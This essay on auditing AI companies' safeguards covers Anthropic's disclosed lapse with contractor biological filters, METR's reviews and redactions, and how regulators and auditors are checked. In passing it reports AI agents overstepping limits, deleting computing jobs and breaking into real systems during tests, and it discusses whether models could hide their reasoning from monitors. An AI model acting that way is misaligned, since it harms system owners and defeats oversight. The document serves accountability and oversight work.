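The reviewer should then re-test a random sample of the entries. If the list has 200 entries and all 20 in the sample work, up to 26 entries could be broken, at the 95% confidence level. The reviewer should therefore test every safeguard whose failure could be catastrophic and sample only the rest.

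For each finding, the audit team should record when it reported the problem, who was responsible for fixing it and when a re-test confirmed the fix. A finding should stay open until that re-test, even if an engineer says the problem is solved. The reviewer should check how long the open findings have been open, and can re-test some of the closed ones.

Finally, someone outside the company should repeat this examination with the same access the team has. Otherwise the outsider can judge only the files that the team chose to keep.

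Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team does part of this job. It can read the passages that the company removes from its public reports, and Anthropic asks it to comment on whether the removals are appropriate. The team also reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models. Reviewing a report's arguments is useful, but it doesn't test the safeguards. For example, a reviewer who reads only the report is unlikely to notice that a filter is missing from a platform the report doesn't mention.

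### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic disclosed a failure of this kind in its *Risk Report* of 14 August 2026. In May 2025, the company released its first models with blocking classifiers, programs that stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

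About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many vendors' checks were too weak to stop the people the filters were meant to block. Anthropic wrote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor.

The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the system kept no record of what the classifiers would have caught. The logs would have shown no dangerous requests from contractors even if contractors had made some.

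Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, reports how Anthropic found the problem. An outside tip in April 2026 had led the company to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They could use Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks. Investigating that tip may have exposed the larger problem, but neither account connects the two.

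The period without filters ended in April. Anthropic then searched the old transcripts and corrected the risk report it had published in February, while the filters were still off. That report had not considered contractors' platforms as a source of risk. The company now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of "very low". It also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

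#### How much the search of old transcripts can rule out

Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both legitimate and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

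This is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about red-teamers. Anthropic wrote that a red-teaming job would have suited an attacker, and such a person's requests would have looked like everyone else's. If a random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts contains no misuse, up to 34 of the 378 could still contain some, at the 95% confidence level. Reading the other 348 would have settled this with little effort, although intent is hard to judge when people are paid to ask for dangerous things.

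Anthropic also argued that real help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, while most of these were short. But the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, and a patient person could have spread a project over many short conversations. Anthropic itself says it wants to keep customers' data for 30 days because some dangerous projects show up only across many requests. Grouping the transcripts by contractor would help find such projects.

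The search also has a detection rate of its own, which Anthropic could measure by planting dangerous requests among the transcripts.

### Which routine checks would have caught it

The simplest check is to use an ordinary contractor's account to send a harmless request that the filter should block. The filters were off from the start, so a test on launch day would have caught the problem, and monthly tests would have caught it within a month instead of eleven. A test through the public app would have missed it because the filter was working there.

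That check depends on someone remembering that contractors' platforms exist. Even if nobody did, the company could detect the missing exchanges by subtracting the number its classifiers examined each month from the number its models answered. The contractors generated about 12 million exchanges a month on average, so the first comparison would probably have left millions of exchanges unexplained.

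An alert for periods with no blocks would also have worked. The 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts amount to about eight a week. If they were spread evenly and working filters would have blocked them, the chance of a week with no blocks was below one in 1,000. Red-teaming often comes in bursts, so one week without blocks might mean little, but a month without any on a platform where people are paid to trigger them should have been investigated.

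An audit team could run all three checks with a few people. It should also list every account exempt from a safeguard and record an owner, a reason and an expiry date for each exemption. In this case, the list would have included the accounts of tens of thousands of outsiders, which carried a flag meant for internal use.

### What a disclosed failure proves

Anthropic's August report and the events around it include other failures whose discovery is easier to trace.

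| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Contractors used an API key to reach models outside their work | An outside tip |
| An unmonitored AI agent deleted many computing jobs | The missing jobs |
| Models reached the internet during tests and broke into real systems | A search that Anthropic began after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure |

The first model break-in happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar's office complains in the letter that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

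The complaint has some force, since no routine check found any of these three failures first. But the three failures aren't a random sample, because a failure that a routine check catches within an hour does little harm and gets less attention. They therefore can't show what share of failures Anthropic's checks catch.

Low monitoring coverage may explain some of the delay. ai.rud.is reports that the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in traffic where one of its monitors examines 0.2% of exchanges. If the monitor picks exchanges at random, a bad exchange has a one in 500 chance of being examined. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also introduced procedures for verifying that test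 environments are sealed, a kind of check that an audit team can repeat.

When a company discloses a failure, outsiders learn that somebody found it eventually and that managers were willing to publish it. The length of the delay also tells them something about failures nobody has found yet. If new failures arise at a steady rate, then on average

**undetected failures at any time = new failures per year × years each one lasts**

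If a company accidentally leaves a safeguard off twice a year and each failure goes undetected for eleven months, it will have an average of about 1.8 undetected failures at any given time. Weekly tests that caught every failure would reduce that average to about 0.02. Nobody has published the real rate for any AI company, but a failure that lasted eleven months is good reason to expect others.

A company that discloses no problems may have just as many as one that does. The Next Web noted in August that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. If customers and regulators treated Anthropic as the least safe company because of what it disclosed, they would be rewarding the others for not looking for problems or not disclosing them.

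### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times since 2025. These reviews are the best public evidence of what the company's internal reviewers let through.

For the October 2025 review, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR read the full report and a draft of the Stress-Testing Team's review. It also saw samples of test data and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not reached a capability threshold. Employees answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the report's argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

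METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but disputed parts of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might pursue simple bad aims without writing them down, in which case the tests might not reveal them.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the final version listed 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues no longer appeared in the final version. Anthropic had revised its report in response to some of those issues, which shows that the review improved the report, but also that Anthropic had sent METR a draft with mistakes its own reviewers could have caught.

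In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of a report on sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One review covered the version of 11 February, and the other covered a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR explained in an appendix how its review had changed between the two.

METR did the same in May for the February report's section on AI that automates research. Models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree, and all of them could be wrong about what the model can do. METR had found this support inadequate. It expected Anthropic to change the public version but recommended that readers use the original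 review. The original review is also better evidence about Anthropic's internal checks, because it describes the section before outsiders helped correct it.

#### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed the August 2026 report twice, with very different access each time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

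A company that can veto reviews can mislead readers even if every published review accurately states that the company removed nothing. For example, if the company vetoes the two worst of ten reviews, the public sees only the other eight and gets too favourable an impression of the company. A reviewer should at least have the right to announce that a review took place and that the company blocked it.

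In November, after the eleven-week assessment inside the company, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research. Having seen the public and private versions of the report and much other internal data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August, Anthropic had described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR's estimate of about twice as fast was for October, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's. METR was criticizing how the company had described the situation in the summer.

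The dispute matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. That week, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving a personal opinion. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

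The order of events is consistent with METR having influenced the decision but doesn't prove that it did, because Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis and had warned that the threshold was close. Dated drafts of the filing would be better evidence.

### What redaction does to a review

Anthropic redacts material that could help people misuse its models or that it considers commercially sensitive. In 2025 the redactions were small, and the public report marked where each one was. METR compared the full and public versions and judged the redactions justified on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers what kind of evidence it had shared privately about the differences between its models.

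In the August 2026 report, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its models from theft and redacted caveats about six of them, without saying which six. For a reader who knows nothing else about the controls, each one has a 60% chance of having a redacted caveat.

Anthropic also redacted a whole incident. It had given its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out what the company knew. According to the review, which took 24 minutes, the incident was among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned, and the company could have published an abstract version. The review also criticised part of the draft as more reassuring than the evidence supported. Anthropic published the review and called the criticisms fair, but did not fully address them before publication.

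The model reviewed a company's assessment of models like itself, and the review noted this conflict of interest. This conflict makes the model's criticisms more informative than its praise. Before relying on such reviews, Anthropic could remove some important facts from a draft and see how many of the omissions the model finds.

METR's November assessment was heavily redacted, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

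Both reasons are plausible, but as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR saw far more in 2026 than in 2025, so Anthropic had more to remove, and more redaction does not necessarily mean that the company has become more secretive. Anthropic could reduce the public's reliance on METR's judgement by letting a second group analyse the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions.

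### METR's pilot at four companies

METR also tried asking several companies the same questions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would deliberately cause harm there. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' step-by-step reasoning and examine non-public evidence.

Each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public report, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Without this statement, readers couldn't tell whether a company had withheld approval for the evidence that mattered most.

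The companies took part voluntarily, and the assessment covered only 16 February to 16 March 2026, so its findings apply to the agents and safeguards those companies had that month. An internal audit team could use the private reports to track each weakness until a re-test confirmed the fix. Outsiders would need to see the team's record of findings to know whether this happened.

The pilot also shows that access can't make up for a narrow scope. Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors throughout that month, and also when METR published its reviews of October 2025 and March 2026. All three exercises concerned harm that models might cause on their own initiative, not people using them to build weapons. Nobody had asked METR to look for missing filters, so not finding them wasn't a failure on its part. But a reader who knew only that outsiders had reviewed Anthropic three times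 might have felt safer than the reviews justified.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published more about how they approve models than about how they re-check safeguards afterwards. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then advises the leadership. A board committee oversees the process. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, company governance bodies review a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level.

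These reviews can stop a bad release, but someone still has to notice if a filter is off on one platform months later. To judge either company's audit work, an outsider would need a list of safeguards with test dates, the results of re-tests, and how long each unresolved finding has been open.

OpenAI's most useful disclosure about its internal checks followed the Hugging Face breach. Around the start of September 2026, it published detailed reports on the incident together with METR and Redwood Research, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On-call staff let the test continue after the June alert, which shows why an audit team should test how people respond to alerts as well as whether the software raises them.

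Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors revealed a problem that outsiders did not already know about, whereas OpenAI had to explain a breach that its victim had made public. Google has also disclosed an incident during testing and took part in METR's pilot, but neither shows how often Google DeepMind's staff re-test safeguards or how many faults they find. There is too little evidence to rank the three companies' internal checks.

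### The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to require a review

One body at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can now require an outside review of a risk report without waiting for managers to arrange it. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, The Next Web and thezvi (2026) reported that the Trust had not required a review as of the August report and recommended that it do so next time.

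METR's two reviews of the August report don't replace this power. Each covered one section, on terms Anthropic agreed to, and neither covered the section on biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the missing filters. The company's policy otherwise promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews from outside the company, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

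The trustees may have had good reasons not to use the power, such as knowing that METR was about to begin work or thinking the August report was candid enough. But an unused power provides no evidence about the safeguards, and outsiders can't tell whether the trustees decided against using it or never discussed it.

Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. The trustees could order a review of its section on biological weapons and ask the reviewer to re-test the filters on every means of accessing the models, including the contractors' platforms. They could also insist that the reviewer choose which accounts to test and that Anthropic have no veto over publication.

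## Choosing who checks the overseer, and where the chain of checks ends

Anthropic's trustees can decide who reviews the company's next risk report. A parliament or city council that wants someone to check a regulator has a similar choice, usually among existing institutions.

A good reviewer does not depend on the overseer, or on the overseer's boss, for money or jobs. It understands the technical work, can see the files, and can make the overseer respond to its findings. It also stays in place long enough to check later what changed. None of the candidates has all of these qualities.

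| Reviewer | Independence | Expertise | Access | Power to compel a response | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public audit office | High | Good on management, often thin on technology | Legal right to records | Moderate, through the legislature | High |
| Parliamentary committee | Fairly high, but members have party loyalties | General | Witnesses and documents, rarely systems | Public questioning | High, but topics change |
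| Standing body for regulators | Depends on who appoints and funds it | Can specialise | Set by its statute | Set by its statute | Depends on the government keeping it staffed |
| Foreign regulators | High, unless they expect a kind review in return | High | By invitation | None | Low |
| Inspectors of private auditors | Fairly high | High, though many are former auditors | Legal right to audit files | High, including fines and bans | High while legislators support them |
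| Researchers and journalists | High, unless they need a company's cooperation | Varies | Mostly public information | Publicity only | Low |

### The candidates at work

The law lets Britain's National Audit Office examine how effectively regulators use their resources. A cross-party group of MPs sets its budget, so ministers cannot cut its funding because they dislike a report. *House of Lords report provides clear direction for regulatory reform* (Bishop, 2024) lists the office's recent work on financial services, the environment and energy supply. But the office's head, Gareth Davies, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that it could not afford to audit every major regulator every three years. It also focuses on value for money, which can be a different question from whether a regulator prevents harm. The New York Comptroller's audit shows how much such an office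 can learn by repeating a regulator's work.

Parliamentary committees usually question regulators from the outside, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee once placed its own specialist advisers inside one. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority wrote reports on the failures of two banks, the Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS. The committee's advisers could read the regulator's papers, talk to its staff and examine drafts. Lord Tyrie, who chaired the committee, later argued that the advisers had considerable influence on the reports. He was assessing his own committee's experiment, but the method did give a committee of generalists both expertise and access.

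The Australian authority that reviews financial regulators is a standing body, but it has had no members since 2023. A standing body can build up knowledge from one review to the next only if some of its people stay on.

Foreign regulators know the work and have little stake in domestic politics. The International Atomic Energy Agency organises teams of nuclear regulators from several countries to review another country's regulator at that country's invitation. A team that visited Japan in 2007 praised its legal framework for nuclear safety and advised it to clarify how two safety bodies divided their work. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a Japanese parliamentary inquiry concluded that the nuclear industry had captured its regulators. The visiting team could only give advice, and it had relied heavily on what its hosts said.

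Outsiders can sometimes find what official reviewers overlook. Environmental groups told the Lords committee that Violation Tracker UK, a public database of the penalties British regulators impose on companies, provides scrutiny of water regulation that would otherwise be lacking. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)* (2024), Lord Cromwell, who sat on the committee, credited campaigners, the media and the committee's own inquiry with revealing that water companies had outplayed their regulators. The campaigners and the media had no power to demand information.

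Whoever commissions a review should choose a reviewer that supplies what the existing checks lack. When the European Commission evaluates its own AI Office in 2028, it will have access and some expertise, but little independence. The European Court of Auditors could supply that independence, but it would probably have to hire people who can test AI models.

### The proposed Office for Regulatory Performance

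The Lords committee proposed its Office for Regulatory Performance in February 2024 because Parliament rarely or never examines most regulators. The committee examined seven regulators in three years, and at that pace it would need nearly 39 years to examine all 90 once. Other committees share the work, but the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the inquiry that 36 of the 116 statutory regulators on its list had not been called to give evidence between 2020 and 2023. The institute's *Parliament and regulators* (2024) adds that a clear majority almost never face meaningful questions about their performance across all their responsibilities.

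Under the committee's design, the Office would be an independent statutory body similar to the National Audit Office. It would answer to Parliament, draw its money from Parliament's budget and employ specialists. It would publish reports that committees would use to question regulators. Julia Black, the law professor who suggested the name, wanted it to assess whether each regulator meets its legal objectives and to look at whole systems of regulation.

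Lord Hollick, who chaired the inquiry, told the Lords that the Office should give each regulator an annual report card. If each report card rested on a thorough review that took one team four months, covering 90 regulators a year would take 30 teams. Reviewing each regulator every five years would take six. Lord Tyrie imagined a body much smaller than the National Audit Office, which suggests either less frequent or less thorough reviews.

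Bishop, of the Institute for Government, argued that the Office would most easily win attention by examining regulators that politicians already care about, but would add most by examining the ones they ignore. It might also duplicate the National Audit Office's work. The UK Regulators Network, which represents regulators, thought that committees could adapt their existing methods instead. They could, but the committee objected that committees lack the time.

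#### The government's reply

The Conservative government replied in May 2024 with reforms that needed no legislation. In its white paper, *Smarter regulation*, it promised a register of all regulators, which Britain did not have. Labour won the election in July and said it would consider the whole subject afresh.

In September the new government announced more about its planned Regulatory Innovation Office, which some peers hoped could take on the role. The minister, Baroness Jones, told them the office would "not be the independent statutory oversight body recommended by the committee", according to Hansard. It would mainly help innovative businesses deal with regulation. As a compromise, Lord Johnson, the former minister who had written the Conservative reply, suggested giving more money and investigatory powers to the Regulatory Policy Committee, the watchdog that already scrutinises departments'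 assessments of new rules.

#### Reviews run by government departments

The government has since built a review programme inside its own departments. In October 2025 it published terms for a review of the Office of Rail and Road, which regulates Britain's railways and monitors its main roads. According to the UK government's *Office of Rail and Road (ORR)*, an independent expert, Richard Judge, would lead the review, supported by officials from the Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Transport. The Department for Transport, which sponsors the regulator, would also monitor any recommendations the government accepted.

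The review's terms excluded any recommendation on whether the regulator should continue to exist. They also excluded its rail duties, because ministers were still reforming them. The government expected reviews to last four months on average. This one gathered evidence from December 2025 to June 2026 and appeared in September.

Judge's team held more than 80 confidential interviews. The summary, published as the UK government's *Independent regulatory review of the Office of Rail and Road* (2026), describes a generally respected regulator that risks falling behind the industry's knowledge as technology changes. It also notes that Britain's railways are consistently among the safest in Europe, but this is weak evidence about the regulator, since careful train operators could produce the same record. The summary does not estimate how many safety failings the regulator's inspectors miss. The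 UK government has said it will work with the regulator to consider the recommendations.

The Department for Business and Trade also publishes a quarterly dashboard of regulators' performance. In May 2026 the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee welcomed the dashboard in its report *Time is money* but asked for a few measures focused on outcomes. Two regulators had listed more than 50 indicators each, and many indicators measured how fast regulators process applications, not whether they approve the right ones.

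Black told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that sponsoring departments may be too involved in regulation to judge it independently. In the committee's *Regulators and growth* (2025), Black also called it "a very worrying sign" that the head of the competition regulator had lost the job for not offering enough ideas to promote growth. If the government that reviews a regulator can also dismiss its leaders, those leaders have a reason to care more about what ministers want than about problems their inspectors miss. The departmental reviews are better than none, but they don't provide the independence the committee wanted.

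### Whether inspecting auditors improves their work

Financial auditing offers the best evidence on whether it helps to check the overseers themselves. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors examine the files from some of a firm's audits and publish the deficiencies they find.

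Researchers need differences in inspection that are unrelated to how good the auditors are. Comparing firms the board inspects often with firms it inspects rarely is not enough, because the frequently inspected firms are larger and have different clients.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found such a difference abroad. Foreign audit firms with clients listed in the United States fall under the board's rules, but some governments, including China's at the time, refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections warned more often that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings manipulation. The two groups of auditors had looked similar before inspections began.

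Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once the American inspection regime covered its auditor, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The study made use of the regime reaching companies at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year-end. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors had identified many deficiencies in auditors' work, those auditors became more likely to report weak controls at clients whose accounts contained errors.

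The three studies use different methods and all suggest that inspection improves audits, so it probably does. They can't show by how much, because nobody has a list of all the errors in companies' accounts. More warnings could also mean that auditors became more cautious without becoming more accurate. Investors can trust an audit that is inaccurate. Countries that refuse inspectors may also differ from others in ways that affect audits. None of the studies measures how many bad audits the inspectors miss.

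According to the board's own figures, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. The drop could mean that auditors improved or that inspectors became more lenient, an ambiguity that affects any count of findings.

Auditors can also prepare for the inspection instead of improving their work. The accounting firm KPMG hired a member of the board's staff who brought a confidential list of the audits inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then reworked some of those files. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty. Inspectors should therefore choose cases late and tell as few people as possible.

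#### An experiment in Gujarat

An experiment with pollution auditors gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded a limit on airborne particles, but independent tests found that 59% did.

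For a random half of the factories in the study, the regulator assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and the auditors later received bonuses for accuracy. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the repeat measurements and how much from the new way of paying. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about the safety of an AI company. But the result is a serious warning about auditors who are not checked and whose clients can replace them.

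#### The American inspector's own future

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the accounting board and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, appoints its members and approves its budget. The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not qualify for the special budget procedure. The commission replaced the board's chair that year. The board was still inspecting auditors in early 2026, but it had less political protection than its two decades of work might suggest.

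### Proposals for checking AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar inspector for AI in January 2026. It would be a non-profit organisation whose standards need final government approval. It could hold bad auditors to account, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation, and should be able to change its methods as fast as the private sector does. They also recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality and publish the results.

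To address auditors' incentives, the proposal would have them disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

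One proposal sets out four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an audit can establish. The lowest level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but this is not yet technically possible. An inspector of auditors would have to check that an audit meets the level its auditor claims.

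Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the difficulties first-hand, but their organisations could also gain work from the proposal and be overseen by the new inspector. If AI companies pay for studies of audit quality, those studies will need protection from the same pressure that the audits face.

#### Licensed private verifiers

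Other proposals would give private organisations a larger role. The state would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces versions of the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

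Several American legislatures have taken it up:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would also report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them.
- Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.
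- California's SB 813, which would have given certified developers a shield from some lawsuits, failed.

Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators or agencies do, and that competition will keep their standards current. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. A strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one, so competition could lower standards.

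The state would license the verifiers, but it could remove the lenient ones only if it could tell which ones they were. A licensing office probably can't tell from the verifiers' own reports, but it can if it plants faults or repeats a sample of their work. It could also copy Gujarat by assigning verifiers to companies and paying them from a common fund. Private experts would still do the checking, but developers could no longer choose who checks them.

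The alternative in the AI Frontiers essay is mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to investigate carefully even if the developer chose it.

Insurance also has gaps, because an insurer has no financial reason to worry about harm that no court will trace to the developer, or about losses above the policy's limit. The largest disasters could exceed what any insurer can pay. Brundage and colleagues also report that insurers have pending requests to governments about excluding AI risks from policies. Insurance seems most useful for frequent, measurable harms, while rare catastrophes need an inspector with a motive other than avoiding payouts.

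### When another check adds little

All these proposals add a check, and its value depends on whether the new checker makes different mistakes from the existing ones. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of faults, and a fault gets fixed if either finds it. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss

**0.30 × 0.30 = 9%**

Now suppose that for half of all faults the checkers always reach the same result, because they use the same test or read the same documents. For those faults, the second checker adds nothing, and both miss 30%. For the other half, their mistakes are independent, and both miss 9%. Together they miss

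**0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 9% = 19.5%**

The table extends the calculation to more checkers, who all share the same results on half of the faults.

| Number of checkers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if half the results are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.4% |

With shared results, the proportion of missed faults never falls below 15%, however many checkers there are. A different kind of checker would help more, even if it were less accurate. Adding just one that misses half of all faults, but independently of the first checker, brings the proportion that both miss down to 15%. An overseer that already has a team of AI specialists reading a company's documents might therefore learn more from test complaints by ordinary users than from a second team of specialists.

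An extra check can also make the others worse. Dame Meg Hillier worried that a new body for regulators would lead existing bodies to stop thinking it was their job to look. If two independent checkers each relax and miss 55% of faults, together they miss about 30%, which is no better than one careful checker who misses 30%.

The overseer can measure how much two checkers' mistakes overlap by giving both the same planted faults. If each misses 30 out of 100 and their mistakes are independent, about nine faults will get past both. If about 20 do, the second checker adds much less than its detection rate suggests.

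### How the chain can end

We can test a checker by comparing its work with facts, even if no higher checker has approved it. The regress problem arises only if we assume that such approval is the only basis for trust. When the New York Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaint line, nobody needed a higher authority to confirm that the Comptroller was honest, because anyone with a phone could repeat the test.

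A chain of checks can therefore end in evidence that many people can test. This requires the reviewer to publish the method, cases and results in enough detail for a stranger to repeat the work. A rival, a journalist or the regulator itself can then expose a mistake or a lie. Knowing this gives the reviewer a strong reason to be careful, even if nobody repeats most of the work.

Checkers can also check each other without any of them having final authority. In New York, researchers, the city department and the Comptroller have all examined employers' bias audits, and researchers could now test the Comptroller's findings. Each can be wrong, but each has different evidence and a reason to point out the others' errors.

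Mutual checking fails if the checkers only vouch for each other. Two auditors who exchange certificates after reading each other's procedures give the public no evidence that either finds faults. If each plants faults for the other to find and publishes the scores, the public gets some evidence of how well both perform. Each checker should also benefit from exposing the other's bad score, or at least lose nothing by it. Regulators from different countries who expect to swap roles next year, for example, may hold back criticism.

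The chain of checks needs to produce enough confidence for the decision at hand, not certainty. Suppose two independent checks have missed nine faults out of 100, and a third would find about six of them. If each fault would do $10,000 of damage, the third check is worth about $60,000, so a council should not pay $100,000 for it. If one of those faults could help someone build a biological weapon, a much more expensive check would be worthwhile.

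### Where the chain stays open

Outsiders can't repeat a review if its evidence is secret. AI companies have legitimate reasons to protect some of that evidence, such as details that would help an attacker, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that publishing more cannot be the whole solution. When a company redacts the evidence behind a review, as Anthropic did with METR's review, readers have to trust the reviewer again. Adding a second reviewer helps much less if the company picks both and shows them the same files.

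Published methods are also of little use to people who can't run them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. They asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. Evaluators who controlled the design but not these resources were at most partly independent. A company that supplies free access can withdraw it after an unwelcome result, and evaluators who know this may avoid looking for such results.

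In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 test of AI agents and translated material into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model. The records show only who did what, so it may have been able to run one. But the institutes named on a report do not provide independent checks if they all relied on the same runs. A fault in the software that ran the models could have led every institute to endorse the same wrong result. Giving a second institute its own access to the models and computing power, then asking it to repeat a sample of the runs, would test for such a fault.

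Even with full access, nobody can repeat a test on a model that the company has deleted, so reviewers should require companies to keep tested models until the next review.

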